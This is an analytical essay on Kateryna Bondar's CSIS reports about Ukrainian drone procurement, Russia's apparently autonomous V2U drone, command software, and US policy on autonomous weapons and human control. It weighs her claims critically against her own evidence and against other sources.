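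In June the Ukrainian General Staff reported that attacks on 16 refineries had cut Russia's refining capacity by 30 per cent. That figure comes from one side in the war, but the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 16, 2026* (2026) adds that Russia had reportedly extended permission for some refineries to sell substandard fuel at home, which suggests real shortages.

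The strikes fell short of destroying the Russian economy. The Washington Examiner's *Ukraine’s drone campaign against Russia’s energy infrastructure takes a toll* judges that Russia's resilience and adaptation kept them from being decisive. They may have mattered more for the fighting. A CSIS report quoted in Axios' *Ukraine proves it can hit Russia almost anywhere* (2026) calls them "classic air interdiction", meaning attacks on supplies before they reach the front.

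A campaign against an economy also has no obvious limit. By August 2026 Ukraine was striking the warehouses of Russia's largest online retailers, and its attacks were killing civilians, though far fewer than Russia's, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Russia-Ukraine Air War Has Entered a New, Deadlier Phase*. In her December remarks, Bondar did not address which parts of an economy Ukraine may lawfully attack.

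### How Ukraine changed its buying

Ukraine could field new drones quickly partly because it had changed how it bought them. Bondar explains the change in CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (July 2025), for which she interviewed more than 50 Ukrainian and American officials, soldiers and business people.

Before the 2022 invasion, the Ministry of Defence relied on state-owned manufacturers, and a new weapon took about 11 years on average to reach the forces. Officials could not buy commercial FPV drones because the military's equipment list had no entry for them, so volunteers raised money to supply them. In 2023 the government created a separate budget for unmanned systems, with simpler rules, and put the state's communications-security agency in charge. It kept the old system for tanks, missiles and artillery.

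Under the new system, units describe a problem, and companies propose solutions, pay for early development and bring the military a working prototype. Soldiers with combat experience help evaluate it, and the military accepts a product that is good enough for the mission. Nearly 700 units may then buy approved equipment directly. Bondar reports that the average time from need to delivery fell to 18 months, and to as little as six for small expendable drones. Part of that improvement must come from the change in what Ukraine was buying, since a small drone takes less time to develop than a missile.

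Bondar estimates that the Ukrainian state spent about UAH 165 billion on commercial technology, mostly drones, in 2025, nearly a third of its spending on weapons. This is consistent with her budget figures, but they do not support her claim that the share approaches half once local budgets and volunteers are included. Adding the UAH 27 billion that the state sent directly to units and the UAH 16 billion that local authorities gave in 2023 raises the share only to between 35 and 38 per cent. Volunteers would have had to contribute well over UAH 100 billion more to bring it to half. Bondar does warn that much military spending is secret and that the government often moves money during the year.

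Her finding that the state paid for almost no early development has also dated, now that Brave1 awards much larger grants.

### What she recommended to the Pentagon

Bondar wants the US Department of Defense to create a similar second track, starting with drones. Fighter jets, submarines and missile defences would stay under the existing rules, because they take years to develop and depend on a few large contractors. Drones and software change too quickly for those rules. US commanders told her that they could not buy products already on the market that would solve their problems, because the products did not fit official requirements, often written more than five years earlier.

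The new track would have its own budget. The Pentagon funds research, purchasing and operations separately, but a drone that needs frequent upgrades has no clear break between those stages. Bondar would therefore use one fund for a product's whole life. She would also assign money to broad missions instead of named items, so that commanders could respond to a new threat without waiting for the next budget. Units would choose from a long list of approved drones that work with military networks.

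Bondar's proposal would cut requirements from hundreds of pages to a description of the problem, preferably no longer than three. Companies would finance their own early work, and the military would test only prototypes ready for field trials. It would buy them through "other transactions", flexible contracts that are exempt from many US procurement rules. Investors would bear the risk of failure, but they would need some prospect of sales, so she wants military customers to pay full price for trials.

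Bondar would also judge cost per mission rather than per drone. As with last-mile navigation, a more expensive drone can cost less overall if it succeeds more often.

Bondar's proposal to lower security barriers is harder to judge. Many start-ups have fewer than ten employees, and demands for clearances, secure premises, cybersecurity checks and control over the origin of components can keep them out of even a trial. Bondar would remove non-critical requirements during early testing and fielding. But those rules address a real danger. She told the Helsinki Commission that almost all of Ukraine's small drones have Chinese cameras, and that a country has to control its supply chains to protect itself. At the same briefing, Sophia Besch, who studies European defence at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested that Europe could speed up clearances by hiring more people to process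 them, which would cost money but would not require a ministry to accept less security.

Bondar's recommendations on testing have fewer drawbacks. Companies often wait six months to a year for access to a US military range, and domestic rules limit jamming there. She proposes easing those rules or testing in allied countries such as Ukraine. AI software in particular needs exposure to the terrain, equipment and countermeasures it will face in use, because a model trained on other conditions may fail.

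Bondar wants each military service to have a permanent unit, with its own funding, where the people who will use a product test it. The Pentagon's existing office for commercial technology, the Defense Innovation Unit, does not control the services' budgets, and they still see it as an outsider. Her talk in May gives a reason to trust users' judgment over a product's appearance. She said armed ground robots, which look most like the popular idea of a war machine, were the least useful kind on the Ukrainian front, while robots that carried supplies and evacuated the wounded were far more useful.

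Finally, she proposes a single digital platform where units would post problems and companies would submit products and see test results. Three existing US platforms do parts of this, but few people use them, so she would make the new one mandatory.

Some American offices already worked the way she recommends. A Navy technology office told her that it had cut the time to define a requirement from three years to three months, and some Navy programmes ran up to 20 trials a year instead of the usual one. These examples are stronger evidence for her proposals than Ukraine's record, because the Navy got these results in peacetime and under US law.

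US policy has since moved towards one of her recommendations. NextGenDefense reported that the Army was preparing an online marketplace to centralise drone purchases and give buyers quick access to vetted products. The marketplace resembles both her list of approved drones and Ukraine's online shops, but the Army took Amazon as its model, and the resemblance does not show that she influenced it. A marketplace would meet her central demand only if units also had flexible money to spend there.

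### The costs of letting every unit buy

Bondar's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital* (CSIS, October 2025) gives more attention than the July report to what had gone wrong in Ukraine. She writes that buying by individual units had been fast but disorderly. The public version of the government-backed marketplace listed more than 550 types of unmanned system, many of which could not share data with Delta. Units at war could not keep track of hundreds of manufacturers, so they often stayed with familiar ones. Because the ministry could not see what the forces were using, it struggled to place the large orders that would let factories expand.

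Central purchasing secured lower prices and built up stocks, but deliveries could take months, and soldiers' complaints rarely reached the engineers.

The ministry responded with DOT-Chain Defence, an online system it began testing in July 2025. The Defence Procurement Agency first signs an open contract with a manufacturer, setting a maximum quantity without committing to buy it. A brigade then picks the drones it wants from a catalogue. The agency orders them, the manufacturer delivers them directly to the brigade, and the agency pays once the brigade accepts them. Soldiers still choose their equipment, while the state controls the money and can combine small orders into large ones.

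Bondar writes that the system is "rapidly becoming the backbone" of digital military procurement, but the trial covered 12 brigades and UAH 1 billion, less than 1 per cent of her estimate for commercial technology that year. The idea of letting units choose online has since spread, as the much larger sales on Brave1 Market show.

A second tool, the mobile app Army+, replaced paper requests for leave, transfers and other personnel matters. Soldiers had been filing almost 20 million a year, and some commanders spent up to 70 per cent of their time on clerical work. The ministry put the cost of processing at about UAH 100 per request, or USD 48 million a year, enough to buy almost 100,000 FPV drones.

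The ministry also surveys soldiers through the app. Their answers led it to create an online course in drone operation and to improve the secure chat in Delta. Bondar considers the surveys reliable because so many people take part, but 370,000 responses to 18 surveys average about 20,600 per survey, or under 3 per cent of the app's 800,000 users. Soldiers who choose to respond may differ from those who don't, so the results are better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are.

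She also overstates the reform's progress. In her conclusions she writes that feedback links between soldiers and manufacturers "are now embedded in Army+", but earlier in the report she says the ministry had not yet introduced them.

### Allies as customers

Better procurement could not make up for a lack of money. By mid-2025, Ukraine's factories could produce about USD 35 billion worth of arms a year, but the ministry's weapons budget was USD 10 billion. In her written testimony of 10 December 2025, *From Production to Procurement*, Bondar describes how allies filled part of the gap by paying Ukrainian manufacturers, an approach known as the Danish model.

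Ukraine's General Staff identifies a need, and the ministry proposes manufacturers with mature products and a record of delivery. Danish officials then examine each company's owners, finances and prices and visit its factory. Once both governments agree, Denmark pays through a separate account for each contract and inspects every batch. The process usually takes two to six months. The first project, 18 howitzers for EUR 50 million, took about two months from agreement to delivery.

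Bondar puts spending through this and similar schemes at about USD 400 million in 2024 and USD 6 billion in 2025. Growth was probably slower than these figures suggest, because she also reports nearly EUR 597 million in weapons from the early rounds. She credits the repeated checks with reducing corruption, and the scheme passed a joint audit by Deloitte Denmark and the ministry's own auditors. The audit is good evidence of sound records, but it cannot show how much corruption the checks prevented.

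The scheme's success had led to five or six national versions by December, each with its own paperwork. The Netherlands signed contracts directly with Ukrainian firms and had to get used to paying 50 to 70 per cent in advance, while Germany paid invoices on contracts signed by the Defence Procurement Agency. Ukraine wanted to standardise the procedures and run more of them through that agency.

### Can the United States copy a wartime system?

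Other speakers at the Helsinki Commission briefing doubted that the United States could adopt all of this. Besch said that European planners prepare mainly for war with Russia, whereas US forces must prepare for a wider range of conflicts. She thought learning from the battlefield and developing drones jointly with Ukraine would transfer well. Major General Karsten Jensen, Denmark's defence attaché in Washington, cited the United States' global strategy and its own defence industry, but still thought the country could learn from Ukraine's speed and its willingness to accept equipment that was good enough.

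Bondar told the commission that governments should accept more risk and shorten testing, because in Ukraine "the battlefield shows what works". US forces have no such daily test. A Ukrainian brigade that buys a bad drone finds out within days, but an American unit might store one for years and discover the fault in its first battle. Shorter testing is therefore more dangerous for the United States, unless the remaining tests are much more realistic.

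Bondar anticipated part of this objection. In July she called Ukraine "not a one-to-one template" and proposed drones as a pilot project, with wider reform only if it succeeded. She also argued that Washington, being at peace, has time to design one coherent system, while Ukraine had to patch several together. In October she went further, warning other militaries against treating decentralisation as a substitute for reform: "Improvisation must evolve into structured systems". On this view, the United States should copy the system Ukraine is now building, which allows local choice within common rules, without repeating the disorder that preceded it.

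She has not settled how much competition that arrangement should allow. In July she wanted many vendors to compete each time a product changed. In December, asked how to reduce dependence on Chinese parts, she pointed to Russia, which selects a few "national champions" and concentrates its resources on them, and suggested that Western governments might do the same for the most essential systems. She offered this only as one idea. Backing a few firms makes it easier to produce at scale and secure supplies, but could shut out the small companies she wanted the Pentagon to let in.

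## Russian autonomy, human control and a wider definition of autonomous weapons, 2026

In March 2025 Bondar wrote that autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. But in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), she concludes that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat" and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. The system is the V2U, a small attack drone with a range of about 40 to 60 km.

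### The V2U

Bondar's evidence comes from V2U drones that Ukrainian forces captured and from their observations of others. The V2Us they intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, so an operator could have reached them in flight. Those from October and November had no means of outside communication. The drones had a computer powerful enough for image recognition, and reportedly a model trained to find vehicles, infrastructure and people. In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled it, and attacked together.

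The later version had no radio link, so nobody could have approved or stopped an attack after launch. But the missing link doesn't show how the drone selected its target. Its crew could have loaded a fixed position before take-off, and under the Pentagon's directive the drone would then be no more autonomous than a cruise missile. The recognition software makes it more likely that the drone searched for targets itself, but a drone could also use a camera and computer only to navigate.

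The May attack is Bondar's best evidence of independent choice by the drones, but those captured over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. She describes no comparable attack by the later version without modems. She also gives no number of civilian casualties.

She is more tentative about cooperation between the drones. Six or seven fly in formation and regroup after losing one. She suggests that they recognise each other by marks painted on their wings, but says this is an inference. Elsewhere in the report, she treats the lack of any observed swarm as a sign that another Russian manufacturer's plans had remained a concept.

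Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless. But Bondar doesn't accept every claim of Russian autonomy. When a Russian company reported that its Lancet drones had hit fast-moving boats, she consulted Ukrainian specialists, who thought the footage showed a person steering. Captured hardware is also easier to check than a manufacturer's success rate. It is therefore fair to call her finding on the V2U "likely", provided the word applies to both the choice of targets and the missing link.

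The report does not estimate how many V2Us Russia uses, but it gives a figure of about 2,200 Russian launches in September 2025 for one version of the Molniya, a cheap mass-produced drone. A Molniya operator chooses the target, and software completes the attack if the signal fails. The Russian AI that Bondar can document in large numbers thus works much like Ukraine's last-mile navigation.

It also depends on foreign electronics. Of 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems, more than half came from US-based companies, including 57 per cent of the processors. China supplied less than 9 per cent.

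### Russian command software

CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, an earlier report in the same series, covers the software that connects drones to commanders and artillery. Russia had worked since the early 2000s on a single automated system for all its forces, similar in ambition to CJADC2, but the system never fully reached front-line units. In early 2025, Russian military scholars wrote that their country still had no full system for managing drones and was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine, which had Delta.

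Russian units instead adopted Glaz/Groza, a set of programs of unknown authorship that began as an artillery aid. A drone operator marks a target in the video, the software calculates the firing data, and an officer sends the order to the guns. CSIS reports that this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. The developers later added flight planning and frequency booking, which Delta's team had built Mission Control to handle. Russia's Defence Ministry also announced its own system, Svod, with field trials due in autumn 2025.

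Russia is in one respect a better comparison for the United States than Ukraine is, because it also had old equipment, large state programmes and a grand plan to connect everything. It made more progress after it turned to smaller tools. But Bondar also blames the plan's failure on outdated state institutes and poor data, so the case doesn't show that central planning alone was at fault.

In Russian doctrine, AI in command systems forecasts and recommends, while commanders decide. If Bondar is right about the V2U, Russia gave that cheap drone more autonomy than it gave the AI in its command systems.

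### Defining the software as a weapon

Bondar's next paper, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (June 2026), moved from what Russia had built to what the United States should regulate. She wrote it with Matt Mande, then a research assistant at CSIS. They describe autonomy at two levels. Autonomy on the platform would let a drone that has lost contact with its operator plan a route, find a target and decide how to strike it. The level above, which they call the orchestration layer, is software that merges sensor data, assigns tasks and coordinates many unmanned systems.

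Their practical argument starts with labour. A single FPV strike in Ukraine typically occupies three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. An army can't expand its drone force very far at that ratio. They also cite the rescue of the two crew members of an American F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026, which took 155 aircraft. The rescue is a good reason to take people out of aircraft, but it has no bearing on whether people should still choose the targets.

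Bondar and Mande think the orchestration layer will soon select targets and order attacks without a person's approval. They would therefore extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether inside a munition or in the software commanding one.

A command program might receive reports of several vehicles, pick one, and send the nearest drone to destroy it. The drone itself has no software for choosing targets. Whether it counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what role a person plays and on whether the regulator considers the drone alone or together with the command program.

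| Who chooses the vehicle | Looking only at the drone | Under the proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| An officer chooses it and the program picks a drone | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| The program proposes it and an officer must approve | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| The program chooses it and sends the drone without approval | Not autonomous, since the drone follows an assignment | The program is an autonomous weapon |

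The last case exposes a gap, though perhaps one of interpretation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so an official could treat the command program as ordinary software. But the directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous only if an operator selected the target, and here no operator did. Together, the program and the drone seem to meet the existing definition of an autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande partly concede this, since they call that definition functional and object instead to how people read it.

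They write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include all three cases in the table, as well as a program that only ranks reports for an intelligence officer. This is much broader than their own definition, which depends on the absence of human intervention. The Pentagon should probably adopt the definition without the broader sentence, because a rule that covers almost all military software would be hard to enforce.

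Just Security argued in July for clarifying the definitions instead of overhauling them, though it agreed that autonomy may come to lie in a network rather than in any one weapon. It also raised a problem that the CSIS proposal leaves open, because the proposal widens the list of things that can select a target without settling what counts as selecting. For example, a brigade might send a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected.

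### Has anyone fielded it?

Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the platform itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the same paper, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

Both statements can be true if they refer to different kinds of autonomy. A drone that finds and attacks a vehicle by itself meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, even if it can't plan a mission or choose among methods of attack. But Bondar and Mande don't make this distinction, and they call the V2U "fully autonomous" in the same passage where they deny that anyone has achieved full autonomy. The second statement also omits the word "likely" and refers to several systems instead of one drone. They use this stronger version to argue that the United States must hurry, but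 the April evidence supports only the weaker one.

They similarly overstate the software when they write that Ukraine and Russia have already fielded an orchestration layer. Delta and Glaz/Groza coordinate drones and share targets, but people still decide on the attacks, so neither system is yet the autonomous decision-maker that the new definition is meant to cover.

### What happened to the directive

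The paper was a response to an order from President Trump, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum, dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required an annual review. The update had to support the adoption of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum did not call for a wider definition of autonomous weapons, but Bondar and Mande note that it requires AI systems, not only munitions, to be controllable.

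A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

The deadline was 3 September. That week, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the update as unfinished and argued that building human control into the systems mattered more than defining them. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued the update or whether any new text covers command software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain it.

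Congress may also write part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase already in the directive. That would make the standard harder for a defence secretary to remove. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't describe what that judgement would involve.

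### What the United States should build

Bondar and Mande think the United States is buying drones quickly but neglecting the software to run them. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven Smart System, which is used for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme and in effect the backbone of CJADC2. Bondar and Mande accept that people use Maven and that it shows what the enemy is doing, but object that it was not designed to plan missions, keep aircraft apart or direct thousands of drones.

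The services continue to build their own systems. The Navy has Project Overmatch, the Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System, and the Army has Next Generation Command and Control, with separate industry teams under Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Drone manufacturers add programs that work mainly with their own products. In May 2026 the Army held an event at which companies tried to make their systems exchange data. Bondar and Mande call it a step in the right direction but only a patch.

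They quote Army Secretary Dan Driscoll telling senators that Delta joins "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network. They do not comment on this claim, although Bondar's own 2024 paper showed that even Ukraine's main artillery program was not fully integrated with Delta.

They propose one system for all the services and five principles for building it:

1. The military should own the software, while private companies develop it.
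2. Units should use it in training and exercises from the first day.
3. It should work with any approved drone, sensor or weapon, whoever makes it.
4. AI should be central to it, and the military should study how the AI behaves and where it fails.
5. Experiments with autonomy should begin now, on American training grounds.

A dispute in 2026 gave the case for public ownership a concrete example. In February, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to support fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Bondar and Mande don't mention the dispute, but they want to protect the software from decisions by company executives. However, a company's refusal can also be a check on the military, and public ownership would remove that check.

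The principle on experiments may conflict with Bondar and Mande's wider definition of autonomous weapons. If orchestration software counts as an autonomous weapon, it would generally have to pass the directive's senior reviews. Delta's team released a new version about every 12 days in 2022, and no senior panel could examine changes at that rate. Stricter classification and faster testing are compatible if small experiments are exempt and reviewers look only at changes to what the software is allowed to decide. Bondar and Mande don't say which experiments or changes would need review.

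Bondar and Mande would give the job to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025 to speed up its work on drones. As a new body outside the services, it could start afresh without protecting older programmes. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request for the group is about USD 54 billion, 240 times its initial budget of USD 225 million. The request shows political support, but they cite no software the group has delivered.

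Their remedy also resembles the problem they describe. They blame American failures on grand designs imposed from above, but they ask one central body to deliver a compulsory system that can handle millions of data feeds. Ukraine's Delta system started smaller, as a map. Their best defence is that the central body would state a simple problem and leave companies and users to solve it, much as Ukraine set common standards that volunteers could build on.

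The Russian scholars compare the prize to the first nuclear weapon, which they say gave its owner a strategic advantage "for a generation". The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. Software is easier to copy than a bomb, and if the scholars are right, Ukraine's lead with Delta was two years at most.

### The planned command

In the June paper, Bondar and Mande expected a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, one placed under an existing command, and hoped it would form around the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. On 30 September Hegseth instead announced a larger Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*.

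The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a Pentagon memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee for commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, though according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation did not pass.

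The plan meets Bondar's demand for high-level backing, but it may not produce the software she wants. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about rapidly building affordable unmanned systems and winning "the cost exchange", and doesn't mention a common system for directing them. Responsibility is also less concentrated than she proposed. In July, Hegseth had created a separate manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*.

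### Her changing view of human control

In 2025 Bondar called full autonomy high risk and expected people to keep making the decision to attack for now. In June 2026 she and Mande wrote that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. They want to move people back from the fighting and eventually "onto the loop rather than in it".

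These positions are mostly compatible, because the 2025 case for human control was based on the software's unreliability. The 2026 paper proposes experiments on training grounds, where a wrong choice doesn't have to kill anyone, and systematic study of the failures.

In 2025 developers had to show that autonomy was safe enough to use, but by 2026 the burden of proof had changed because Bondar also counted delay as a danger. Her new evidence concerns what Russia is willing to do, and none of it shows that software has become better at telling soldiers from civilians. She and Mande give no error rates, and the V2U attack of May 2025 is a warning against relying on such software. Their argument justifies testing now, but not removing human approval in combat.

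Their idea of supervision has the same gap as last-mile navigation, because nobody can override a drone after losing the link to it. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". By that definition, a drone that loses its link in flight is no longer controllable.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes dropping the language of loops and concentrating on the judgement a person makes before releasing a weapon. The Congressional Research Service likewise notes that human judgement, as the Pentagon uses the term, does not require a human in the loop. A commander could then be responsible for limiting a drone's search area, search time and targets. This would suit Bondar's argument better than a promise of supervision, but it would require more of the software, since nobody could correct a mistake.

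Ukraine had not gone that far by mid-2026. Target recognition and navigation aids were routine, but the typical crew Bondar and Mande describe still included a commander who decided whether to attack. Since 2025, the number of drones with such aids had changed much more than who chose the target.

### Humanitarian objections and the treaty talks

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would put civilians in grave danger because the weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants. It also reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgement. If so, Bondar is urging faster experiments just as one of the safeguards she could rely on is weakening.

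Other critics object to autonomous weapons even when they are accurate. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Arms-control advocates want binding rules before these weapons spread. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to begin negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons under the UN convention on conventional weapons.

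Bondar and Mande don't discuss the laws of war, but their paper contains the basis of a reply. A treaty limited to drones and missiles could leave out the software that chooses their targets, which Bondar and Mande's definition would include. Experiments on a training ground could reveal dangerous failures before they happen in war. American restraint would not stop Russia from using the V2U. These points are a strong reply to critics who worry about errors and accountability, but a weak one to Gillibrand, whose objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

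The outcome in Geneva supports Bondar's doubts about waiting for others. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that most states favoured a legally binding agreement in November 2026, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reported that the meeting ended without a mandate for a treaty after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that the 128 countries agreed to keep talking until 2028. Russia, which Bondar believes has already fielded an autonomous weapon, thus helped ensure that no treaty will restrict it soon.
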